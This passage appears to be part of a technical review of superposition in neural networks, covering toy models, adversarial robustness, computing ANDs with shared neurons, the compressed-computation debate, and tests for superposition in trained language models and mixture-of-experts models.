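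Features that never occurred together were stored in opposite directions, where their interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Features that always occurred together were stored in orthogonal directions when there was room, since any overlap would cause interference every time they were active. When a model stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features within each set always occurred together, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal and the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks do the same, researchers could study a narrow type of text almost as if there were no superposition.

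With three pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions, the members of each pair couldn't all be orthogonal. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As p rose, the pairs began to merge. A merged pair has a single direction for (a + b)/√2, and the model loses the difference between a and b. One pair had merged when p was between about 0.05 and 0.15, and all three had merged by 0.25. The solution then resembled principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most.

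Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between correlated features can be useful in itself. The simplest case is two features that always have the same value, f. Suppose a model stores both in one dimension, each with weight 0.71, so that h = 0.71f + 0.71f ≈ 1.41f. Multiplying h by 0.71 to read either feature gives f, which is correct. Half of this reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference.

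The same happens whenever the features have at most m degrees of freedom, the case in which a linear decoder can recover them all. After subtracting the averages, the interference in the best linear model's reading of feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

which is exactly what the feature's own contribution lacks. This solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared lengths add up to m, whereas a model that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a squared length of about one for each of the n features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours helpful interference.

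In practice, the data only approximately have so few degrees of freedom, and a model can combine the two methods. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU models on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, so that each feature was most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the models arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they arranged them in opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

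Prieto and colleagues then used real text with known features. Each of 10,000 common words served as a feature, with a value of 1 if the word appeared in a passage from Wikipedia and 0 if it didn't. A model with 200 dimensions put words with related meanings close together, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of December. A passage that mentions December therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", and such passages often do mention Christmas. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to that reading cancel.

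This result differs from the finding that co-occurring features become orthogonal, partly because the data differed. In Elhage and colleagues' sets, the features' values varied independently whenever the features were active, so one value was little help in predicting another. The number of dimensions also matters, since both studies found that correlated features share directions when dimensions are scarce. The word experiment shows that co-occurrence alone can produce clusters and circles like those researchers have found in language models. But the model in that experiment only had to reproduce a list of words. A language model may arrange the months in a circle for other reasons, such as because this helps it work out which month comes next.

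### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to cause a large error. An attacker can use superposition to cause such an error. Through interference, every feature that overlaps with feature i affects its reading, so slight changes to many of them at once can add up to a large error.

When feature directions have length one, the dimensionality Dᵢ determines the size of this effect. The most damaging change of a given length alters each input feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. Leaving aside the ReLU, the squared error it causes is proportional to Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which equals 1/Dᵢ. Compared with a feature that has its own dimension, the squared error is therefore twice as large for a feature in an opposite pair and 2.5 times as large for one in a pentagon.

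Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples, using changes one-tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the models on adversarial examples reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the changes were 80 per cent as long as the input. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, since other theories explain these examples without superposition.

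Ilyas and colleagues proposed one of those theories in 2019. They argued that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help with prediction but that small changes can destroy. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combines the two ideas and proposes that adversarial training makes a model give up its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions.

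He trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, giving equal weight to ordinary and adversarial inputs. These models dropped more features than models with ordinary training. To find out which features they dropped, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, and treated the 70 weaker ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tested. At the two sparsest levels, models with ordinary training dropped none.

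Two choices in the experiment make this result less surprising. Elimadi chose levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was already known to make models drop more features, and left out the denser and sparser settings where the two kinds of training differed little. The attacks were also very large compared with the weak features. At the sparsest level, about three strong features are active at once, so a typical input has a length of nearly 10 and an attack has a length of about 1. The weak features never exceed 0.2, so an attack can easily overwhelm any of them, and a model gains little from learning to reproduce them under attack.

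## Computing with features that share neurons

The toy models so far have mostly had to reproduce the features they stored. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French legal text" from "French" and "legal text".

Computing with features that share neurons is harder than storing them, because a neuron applies its nonlinear function after adding its inputs. When a layer only stores features, their contributions add up, and a later layer can approximately recover each feature's value with a dot product. But if two feature values, a = 3 and b = −2, reach the same ReLU neuron, it outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, whereas separate neurons would output 3 and 0. No later layer can recover the 3 and 0 from the 1 alone.

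### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute in spite of this. It had 100 input features, each of them positive, negative or (usually) zero, and it had to output the absolute value of every one. Since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

a network without sharing needs two neurons for each feature, or 200 in total. This one had 40, enough for 20 features. When the features were sparse, it learned to share neurons among them, and several neurons worked together to produce one output.

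One recurring pattern, or motif, combines unequal weights with an inhibiting neuron. Suppose a neuron handles positive values of two features, a and b. If all its weights are 1, then a = 1 on its own correctly gives 1 for |a| but also gives 1 for |b|, and b = 1 causes the same error in |a|. If the neuron instead reads a with a weight of 2 and writes to |a| with a weight of 1/2, and reads b with a weight of 1/2 and writes to |b| with a weight of 2, both features still produce the right value in their own outputs, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. When b = 1 on its own, the neuron's value is 1/2 and the error in |a| falls to 1/4, but when a = 1 on its own, the neuron's value is 2 and the error in |b| rises to 4.

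The product of the two leaks is always 1, so no choice of weights can make both small. Unequal weights concentrate the error in one output, where another neuron can correct it. If a second neuron is active whenever a is positive and subtracts 4a from the output for |b|, the ReLU on that output sets any negative result to 0. The output can still be wrong when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, it is 0 instead of 1. The correction saves neurons only if the second neuron also does other work. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment establishes this mechanism only in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues inspected.

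### Computing every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network by hand to find out how far sharing can go. Their features are either on (1) or off (0), and the task is to compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND:

A AND B = ReLU(A + B − 1)

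But n features have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each, and add a constant of −1. A neuron is then active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of A and B, they average the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

A small example shows why this works. Six inputs, A to F, have 15 pairs, but ten neurons are enough if we choose their subsets carefully:

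ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Every pair appears in exactly two subsets. If only A and B are on, the neurons ABC and ABD have the value 2 − 1 = 1 and the other eight are 0. The reading for "A and B" is the average of ABC and ABD, which is 1. The reading for "A and C" is the average of ABC and ACE, or 0.5, and the reading for "C and D" is 0. No false reading exceeds 0.5 when at most two inputs are on, so a threshold of 0.75 gives all 15 answers correctly.

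The scheme can fail when three inputs are on. If A, C and D are on, then ABC and ABD both have the value 1, so the reading for "A and B" is 1 even though B is off.

Larger networks can average over more neurons. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, where each input connects to each neuron with probability 0.05, a pair of inputs shares about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. If inputs A and B are both on, all 25 of their shared neurons are active and the reading for "A and B" is 1. If A and another input C are on instead, only the neurons among those 25 that also connect to C are active. There are usually one or two of these, so the reading for "A and B" is about 0.05. The network has about 50 times as many pairs as neurons, although a few pairs will by chance share too few neurons to give a reliable average.

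The connection probability must be low enough that a third input rarely activates a pair's neurons, but high enough that every pair shares several neurons. Hänni and colleagues set it to (log n)²/√m. The error then shrinks roughly like 1/√m, and for a fixed number of active inputs k, the network needs on the order of (log n)⁸/ε² neurons to keep every reading within ε of the right answer. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is still large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features.

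These figures assume that each input arrives on its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a neuron can't connect to a chosen subset directly. It has to add up the readouts of all the features in the subset, and each readout brings some interference even when its feature is off. The theorem for this case requires about √n/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. (The abstract of the paper gives the larger figure of n^(2/3), which also appears in the result for deep networks below.)

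### Why errors build up, and how to remove them

An approximate answer may be good enough at the end of a network but cause trouble in the middle. Suppose two features are on and their readings are both 1.1 instead of 1. A neuron that computes their AND outputs 1.1 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.2, which doubles the error. If the next layer combines two such results, it outputs 1.4, and the layer after that outputs 1.8. Interference within each layer adds further errors, and the total can grow exponentially with depth.

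Hänni and colleagues require more of a stored feature than linear separability, which means only that a threshold on some linear readout separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. They prove that two features can each be linearly separable even when no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable. In their example, the inputs fill a square, and the features are "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". Some inputs with a feature lie arbitrarily close to inputs without it, and a layer with finite weights can't separate all such pairs by a fixed distance. Hänni and colleagues therefore require the readout to stay within a small ε of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent, which leaves a gap that the next layer can use.

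The gap also makes it possible to remove errors. The function

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

is 0 for every x below 1/3 and 1 for every x above 2/3. It turns a reading of 0.2 into 0 and a reading of 1.2 into 1. If a layer applied this function to every feature separately, however, it would need two neurons for each feature, and the purpose of sharing is to use fewer neurons than features.

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues rounds mixtures of features instead. It assigns each feature a random set of about √(m/k) coordinates, with a random sign for each. It reads all the features from the old activation vector, adds each reading, with the assigned sign, to the coordinates in that feature's set, and then rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The staircase function that does this takes eight ReLUs per coordinate. If the errors in a coordinate add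 up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely. The resulting vector contains each active feature in its new direction, without the errors that earlier layers passed on. The features still overlap, so reading them still involves some interference.

Two things can go wrong. Several active features may share a coordinate, and their sum may fall outside the range of the staircase. This is rare if k is small. The other problem limits the number of features. For a fixed k, each coordinate adds up the readings of about n/√m features, almost all of them off, and each reading has an error of about 1/√m. With random signs, the total error is typically

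√(n/√m) × 1/√m = √n / m^(3/4)

This stays below 1/3 only if n is at most on the order of m^1.5. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 260,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

By alternating AND layers with correction layers, Hänni and colleagues obtain a deep network that imitates a logical circuit with n gates in each layer. The network needs about n^(2/3)k² neurons in each layer, again up to logarithmic factors, and twice as many layers as the circuit. It works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k gates are on in every layer. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the single-layer theorems. (Whether real language models correct errors in a similar way is a matter for the section on tests in trained models.)

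### The gap between storing and computing

A construction shows that a certain number of neurons is enough, but not that so many are needed. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) also proved a lower bound on the number needed. If the number of active features is fixed, on the order of log n′ dimensions can store n′ on-off features, as in the earlier section on capacity. Computing those features takes at least on the order of √(n′ log n′) neurons for the tasks that Adler and Shavit studied.

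The simplest of these tasks is a permutation, which moves each feature's value to another feature's place. There are n! permutations of n features. If one architecture can carry out any of them by changing only its weights, then different permutations need different weights. Specifying one of the n! permutations takes log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n, so the weights must contain at least that many bits. A matrix that connects m neurons to m neurons has m² weights. If the network has a fixed number of such matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must grow at least as fast as n log n, so m must grow at least as fast as √(n log n).

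For a million features, log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million bits, which an m × m matrix of 16-bit weights can hold if m is at least 1,075. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights contains about 268 million bits, enough to specify a permutation of about 12 million features. We saw earlier that the same width can store 10¹¹¹ features when one is active at a time, as it is here.

The other main task in the paper is to compute n′ pairwise ANDs from a given list. Because there are so many possible lists, this task again requires about n′ log n′ bits.

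Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make mistakes on some inputs. If a network may be wrong on a tenth of inputs, two functions that differ on more than a fifth of them still can't share the same weights, because one network can't be right on nine-tenths of the inputs for both. The family of tasks contains enough functions that differ this much for the bound to keep the same form, as long as the network is right more than half the time. Shi and colleagues point out that, for the AND tasks, errors are counted over inputs where both members of a listed pair are on. If errors were counted over all possible pairs, a network that always output zero could be right almost every time.

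The bound applies to outputs in a specified order, and the version for unordered outputs is weaker. Converting bits to neurons assumes a fixed depth and fixed precision. Most importantly, the bound concerns an architecture that must be able to carry out every task in the family. A particular task may need much less information in the weights. For example, the permutation that leaves every feature in place needs none.

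This is why the result doesn't contradict Hänni and colleagues, whose network computes about n²/2 ANDs with roughly √n neurons. It always computes all of them, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. Its size also excludes the readouts that pick out each AND. A trained language model computes one function, so the bound limits it only to the extent that this function is as hard to specify as a typical member of such a family. Much of the information about the world that a model stores is plausibly arbitrary in this way, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

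Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any list of n′ ANDs without error using on the order of √n′ log n′ neurons, with at most two inputs on and with the inputs and outputs both in superposition. When no input is part of many ANDs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to that set. The neurons then add the inputs and subtract 1. In Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs network, each input has a random set of neurons instead, and an AND uses the neurons its two inputs share. Adler and Shavit use something closer to this second scheme for inputs that are part of many ANDs, because those inputs would cause too much interference under the first. Allowing v inputs to be on at once multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v2ᵛ log n, which soon becomes impractical as v grows. Adler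 and Shavit report that later work found the first scheme, which assigns neurons by output, in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

### Does training find such solutions?

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, as a test case for methods that decompose trained weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same network and describes its set-up. The network has 100 input features and 50 ReLU neurons, and the correct output for each feature is x + ReLU(x), where x is the feature's value. A fixed random matrix W_E maps the features to directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their result to it, and multiplying by the transpose of W_E then gives the outputs. Because the stream already carries x,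 the neurons should only have to supply ReLU(x).

Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. An active feature takes a random value between −1 and 1. Ignoring its ReLU produces no error when the value is negative and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive, or 1/6 overall. Since half of the 100 features would have no error, the average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs.

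Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the embedding. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. Reading the stream with the transpose of W_E therefore returns (I − M)x instead of x, where I is the identity matrix and M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The neurons have to make up the difference between the correct output and what the stream already supplies:

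x + ReLU(x) − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx

The extra term Mx is linear and mixes a little of every other feature into each target. It was included in the task unintentionally.

Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original setup with a plain one-layer network trained to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, and it reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing term Mx and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. When they used random matrices for M and increased the size of the entries, the loss fell until the entries had a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again. The neurons also read and wrote mostly along the 50 or so directions in which M was strongest.

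These results are good evidence that the advantage came from the mixing term. A network that was sharing neurons to compute 100 ReLUs should have kept some of its advantage when the term disappeared. It is less clear how the network uses the term. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars.

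In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). The network still computed only half of the 100 features when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in this dispute.

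The fourth power matters because it penalises large errors more heavily than squaring does. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of about 0.71 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 either way. The fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so spreading the error gives a lower loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same effect with every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8.

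They found that the network gives each feature a code, a set of five to seven neurons to which the feature connects with large positive weights, averaging 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative, at about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its code become active. The output weights, which read the feature back from the neurons, closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. Because any two codes share few neurons, reading a feature this way mostly means adding up the values of the neurons in its code.

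To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the neuron values produced by one feature onto the neurons in another feature's code. The largest output switched to the other feature in every pair they could test, namely those with codes of equal length. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas computing half of the features and ignoring the rest gave 28 times the trained loss. Codes designed by hand gave 1.12 times the trained loss when they overlapped as little as possible, and 1.7 to 1.9 times when overlap wasn't minimized. So the choice of neurons for each feature hardly matters as long as the overlaps are small.

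Sharing neurons still causes errors, because an active feature leaks into the outputs of other features that use the same neurons. The network limits these errors by shrinking all its outputs, to about 81 per cent of the correct value according to Shi and colleagues.

Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that training can produce shared computation, because the target has no mixing term and the mechanism has held up in direct tests. The codes resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but the features here have continuous values and there is only one layer, with no error correction. The result also depends on an unusual loss. Squared error was enough to make features share dimensions in the toy models that only stored features, but it was not enough to produce shared computation here. Language models are trained on a third loss, which depends on the probability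 they give to the correct next token, so the experiment does not show how much computation of this kind they learn.

### Readable without being used

Probing for computed features doesn't settle the question, because a probe may be able to read "A and B" from a layer's activations even if the layer never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable.

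Four neurons are enough to see why. Let their weights for A and B be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with no added constant. The readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others:

| Inputs on | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
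| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Halving the readout gives exactly "A and B". In a wide layer with random weights, each combination of signs for any pair of inputs occurs in about a quarter of the neurons, so the same method works for every pair. Other active inputs add noise, but it averages out over the neurons, leaving an error of about 1/√m for a fixed number of active inputs. The readout also has to be rescaled according to how many inputs are on.

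Nobody trained this layer to compute any of these ANDs, and nothing after it uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain a puzzling observation by Samuel Marks, who found that probes on language models could read the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of concepts, which is true when exactly one of the two is present. Since

A XOR B = A + B − 2(A AND B)

a linear probe can read the XOR wherever it can read A, B and their AND. A model could therefore pass such a test for a combination that plays no part in its behaviour. Hänni and colleagues extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, some of whose latents may describe properties that are readable from the activations but that no later layer uses.

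## Tests for superposition in trained language models

Researchers don't have a list of a trained language model's features, so they can't inspect its geometry as they can a toy model's. This makes it hard to check whether feature directions overlap and whether feature values can be recovered, the two conditions for superposition. For the features to explain what the model does, later layers must also use them.

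Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, which helps in judging how far a test goes. The weakest claim is that the activation vector carries some information about the feature. A stronger claim is that a stated kind of decoder can read its value accurately. Beyond these, a researcher may claim to have:

- identified the feature's direction
- replaced the activation vector with a reconstruction without changing what the model does
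- changed the model's behaviour through the feature
- predicted the results of interventions that played no part in building the explanation.

A result at one level doesn't establish the claims at the other levels. Showing superposition also requires counting features, because the claim has to hold for more than m features in the same m-dimensional layer.

### Probing a few neurons at a time

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested whether sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons, could detect over 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe succeeds with a single neuron, that neuron may respond almost only to that property. If it needs several, the model has spread the property over them.

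Compound words such as "social security" gave the clearest sign that features share neurons. The probe had to distinguish the compound from text in which only one of the two words appeared. In early layers, the neurons that responded to a given compound also responded to many unrelated word combinations, but several neurons together identified it well. For example, if one neuron responds to phrases A, B and C and another to A, D and E, only A activates both.

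This is evidence against each compound having its own neuron that earlier researchers had failed to find. The features could still be orthogonal but at an angle to the neurons, which would also make neurons polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues probed for far fewer properties than a layer has neurons, so a rotation could in principle give each property its own coordinate.

A probe that detects a compound such as "social security" does not show that the model computes the compound for a purpose. The compound is the AND of two simpler features, and a probe can read such ANDs even from a layer with random weights. With random weights, however, the probe has to average over many neurons, so a probe that succeeds with only a few neurons is better evidence of purposeful computation than one that uses the whole layer.

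Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to features of the context, such as the language of the text. But the model may not depend much on a neuron that detects a feature well, because other neurons may carry the same information.

The later search for neurons specific to two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B covered more properties, but its 1,500 phrases are still fewer than the neurons in one layer of the model.

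### Token overlaps and the scaling of loss

Another approach is to derive a numerical prediction from superposition and compare it with real models. The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that interference is a large part of the reason.

They began with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but gave the features unequal frequencies. The feature of rank i was active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency fell faster with rank when α was larger. To control the amount of superposition in the model, they added a training term that pushed the lengths of the feature directions towards either zero or one.

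Without superposition, the model stores the m most frequent features and ignores the others. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, this gives

loss ∝ 1/m^(α−1)

The exponent depends on the data. Doubling the width divides the loss by about 1.4 when α = 1.5 and by 2 when α = 2.

With strong superposition, the model stores nearly every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap between evenly spread directions is about 1/m in a model of width m, so doubling the width halves the loss for any feature frequencies that aren't too uneven. In toy models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues measured how loss falls with width and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different frequency distributions. When a few features were much more common than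 the rest, the exponent rose above 1.

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues needed a list of features, and they used the vocabulary. Each token counts as one feature, with its unembedding vector as the feature direction. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with models from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between tokens roughly followed 1/m, although the points were scattered. They then measured each model's loss on four datasets and fitted

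L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and a throughout. The constant L₀, which stands for loss that extra width can't remove, had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate calculation from the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

If tokens are the right features, these results are evidence against the idea that language models store only the most frequent ones. Every token has an unembedding vector of nonzero length, and token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. Without superposition, the loss at α = 1 should be proportional to log(n/m). For a vocabulary of 50,000, widening the model from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would cut the width-dependent loss by about a third, compared with three-quarters under the 1/m law.

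The overlaps are weaker evidence. Fifty thousand vectors in 4,096 dimensions have to overlap, and random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained unembedding matrix would pass this part of the test. A model's scores also don't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors, as Park and colleagues showed.

The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models are usually deeper, so some of the improvement may come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of width and depth. They argue that in a well-proportioned model the losses due to limited width and limited depth should be similar, which would leave the exponent near 1 if both fell at the same rate. They also mention a toy model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise. Averaging over those parts also gives a loss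 proportional to 1/m, but they doubt that language models have enough spare parameters for this explanation to apply.

Even if the explanation is right, it covers only the output head, the last step of the model. Properties such as "this text is French" have no row in the unembedding matrix, and the analysis doesn't examine the neurons or the residual stream in the middle of the network. It also treats the easiest case for superposition, in which only one feature is active (k = 1). To connect overlap with a language model's loss, Liu and colleagues assume that the final vector points in one token's direction. Middle layers presumably hold many active features at once.

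The account also predicts that, if tokens are the relevant features, the part of the loss due to width will disappear when m reaches the size of the vocabulary. If this part keeps falling beyond that point, the output layer must be distinguishing more things than there are tokens. Liu and colleagues have not ruled this out.

### Estimating capacity from the embedding matrix

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measures the cosine similarity of every pair of token vectors in a model's embedding matrix. In many models most pairs are close to orthogonal, while pairs of related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", form a tail of higher values. Guha takes the mean similarity plus two standard deviations as ε, the largest overlap allowed between unrelated directions. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this gives ε = 0.0645.

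He then estimates how many directions fit into the space if no two overlap by more than ε. A formula fitted to random vectors gives about 277, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs directions much better than chance does. To imitate this, he had an optimiser arrange up to 32,000 vectors so as to minimise their largest overlap, and fitted a new formula to the results. Its simplest version is

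n ≤ m e^(mε²/1.293)

A version with four fitted constants, which he uses for his estimates, gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

Both versions fit the optimised vectors well, but the simple one gives about 2.2 billion directions for the same model, more than 50 times as many as the other. They differ because both extrapolate from at most 32,000 vectors to millions or billions. A small change in ε has an even larger effect. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha considers the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

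The comparison with 277 also uses two different definitions of ε. The formula for random vectors requires every pair's overlap to stay below ε, but Guha's rule sets ε at the mean plus two standard deviations, which some pairs exceed. Overlaps between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's rule would give an ε of about 0.03 whether there were a thousand directions or a billion. Llama's token vectors have an ε twice as large, so the fact that there are 32,000 of them is no evidence that training packed them unusually well.

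The estimate makes it hard to argue that a model has no room for more directions than dimensions. As Guha says, it doesn't show whether the model uses that room. He also has to assume that features tolerate the same overlap as input tokens, which nobody has checked in the intermediate layers. The estimate counts directions, but the number of feature values that can be read depends on how many features are active together.

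The method gives no usable result for some models. One group consists mostly of smaller models that use the same embedding matrix for input and output. In these models, ε exceeds 0.2 and the average similarity between tokens is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. With 2,048 dimensions and ε = 0.25, the formula allows 2 × 10²⁰ directions. Such models might still keep their features nearly orthogonal in later layers, but we can't determine this from the embedding matrix.

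### Mixture-of-experts models

If superposition arises because a model has too few dimensions for many sparse features, a different architecture might need less of it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then keep neurons for rare properties without running them on every token. An ordinary model, called a dense model, runs all its neurons on every token.

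Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts toy models that reconstruct 100 equally important features. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the mixture-of-experts models divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored more features per dimension than any of the mixture-of-experts models, which tended to stay near one. It also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

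This is because features in different experts don't compete for the same dimensions. A model could avoid superposition altogether by having one expert for every combination of active features. This would take about 75 million experts for 100 features with five active at a time, so it is a limiting case and not a practical design.

Part of the reported trend may come from how Chaudhari and colleagues measure superposition. They average the features per dimension over the experts, weighting each expert by its share of the output, and then divide by the number of experts active at once. If the shares already add up to one, as their description implies, the division makes the figures too low by a factor of two for the model with 10 experts and a factor of five for the one with 20. The division doesn't affect the figure for the model with four experts, which uses one at a time, and that model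 also showed less superposition than the dense model.

Two studies comparing real mixture-of-experts language models with dense ones had similar findings. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) used sparse probes of 1 to 64 neurons to detect concepts related to personalisation. The probes worked better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and the gap remained wide when the probes could use only one neuron.

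Matching the active parameters makes it unlikely that the difference comes only from the amount of computation per token. But a mixture-of-experts model still has more neurons in total, which gives the probe more candidates. The router also restricts which tokens reach each neuron. If a neuron's weights would respond to both French text and tax law, but the router never sends tax law to its expert, the neuron will look monosemantic.

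These probes measure polysemanticity, which can change without any change in superposition. All the experts also read from and write to the same residual stream. Even if each expert neuron responded to only one feature, the stream might still have to carry more features than it has dimensions.

### Error correction along feature directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests a prediction about how models compute with features, whereas the tests above concern how features are stored. If a model computes with overlapping features, it has to suppress interference without suppressing the features. It should therefore respond more readily to a change along a feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

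The researchers took an activation vector from an early layer, usually layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer had moved. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones eventually pushed this movement past a set threshold.

They found the rotation needed for each of two directions separately, and then for mixtures of the two. Let a and b be the amounts of change along the two directions, each measured as a fraction of what that direction needs on its own. The mixtures that just reached the threshold closely fitted a curve of the form

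aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the curve is a circle. An even mixture reaches the threshold at a = b = 0.71, which is the same total size as the change needed along one direction alone. With p = 3, an even mixture reaches it at a = b = 0.79, and the total size is 12 per cent larger. As p grows further, the curve approaches a square, and the model comes closer to responding only when one of the directions reaches its own threshold.

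A value of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition, because the response would then depend on an m × m matrix, which can't favour more than m directions over all their mixtures. If the model were equally sensitive along every axis of that matrix, it would be equally sensitive to every direction. Otherwise, some mixtures of strong features would have more effect than the weakest features.

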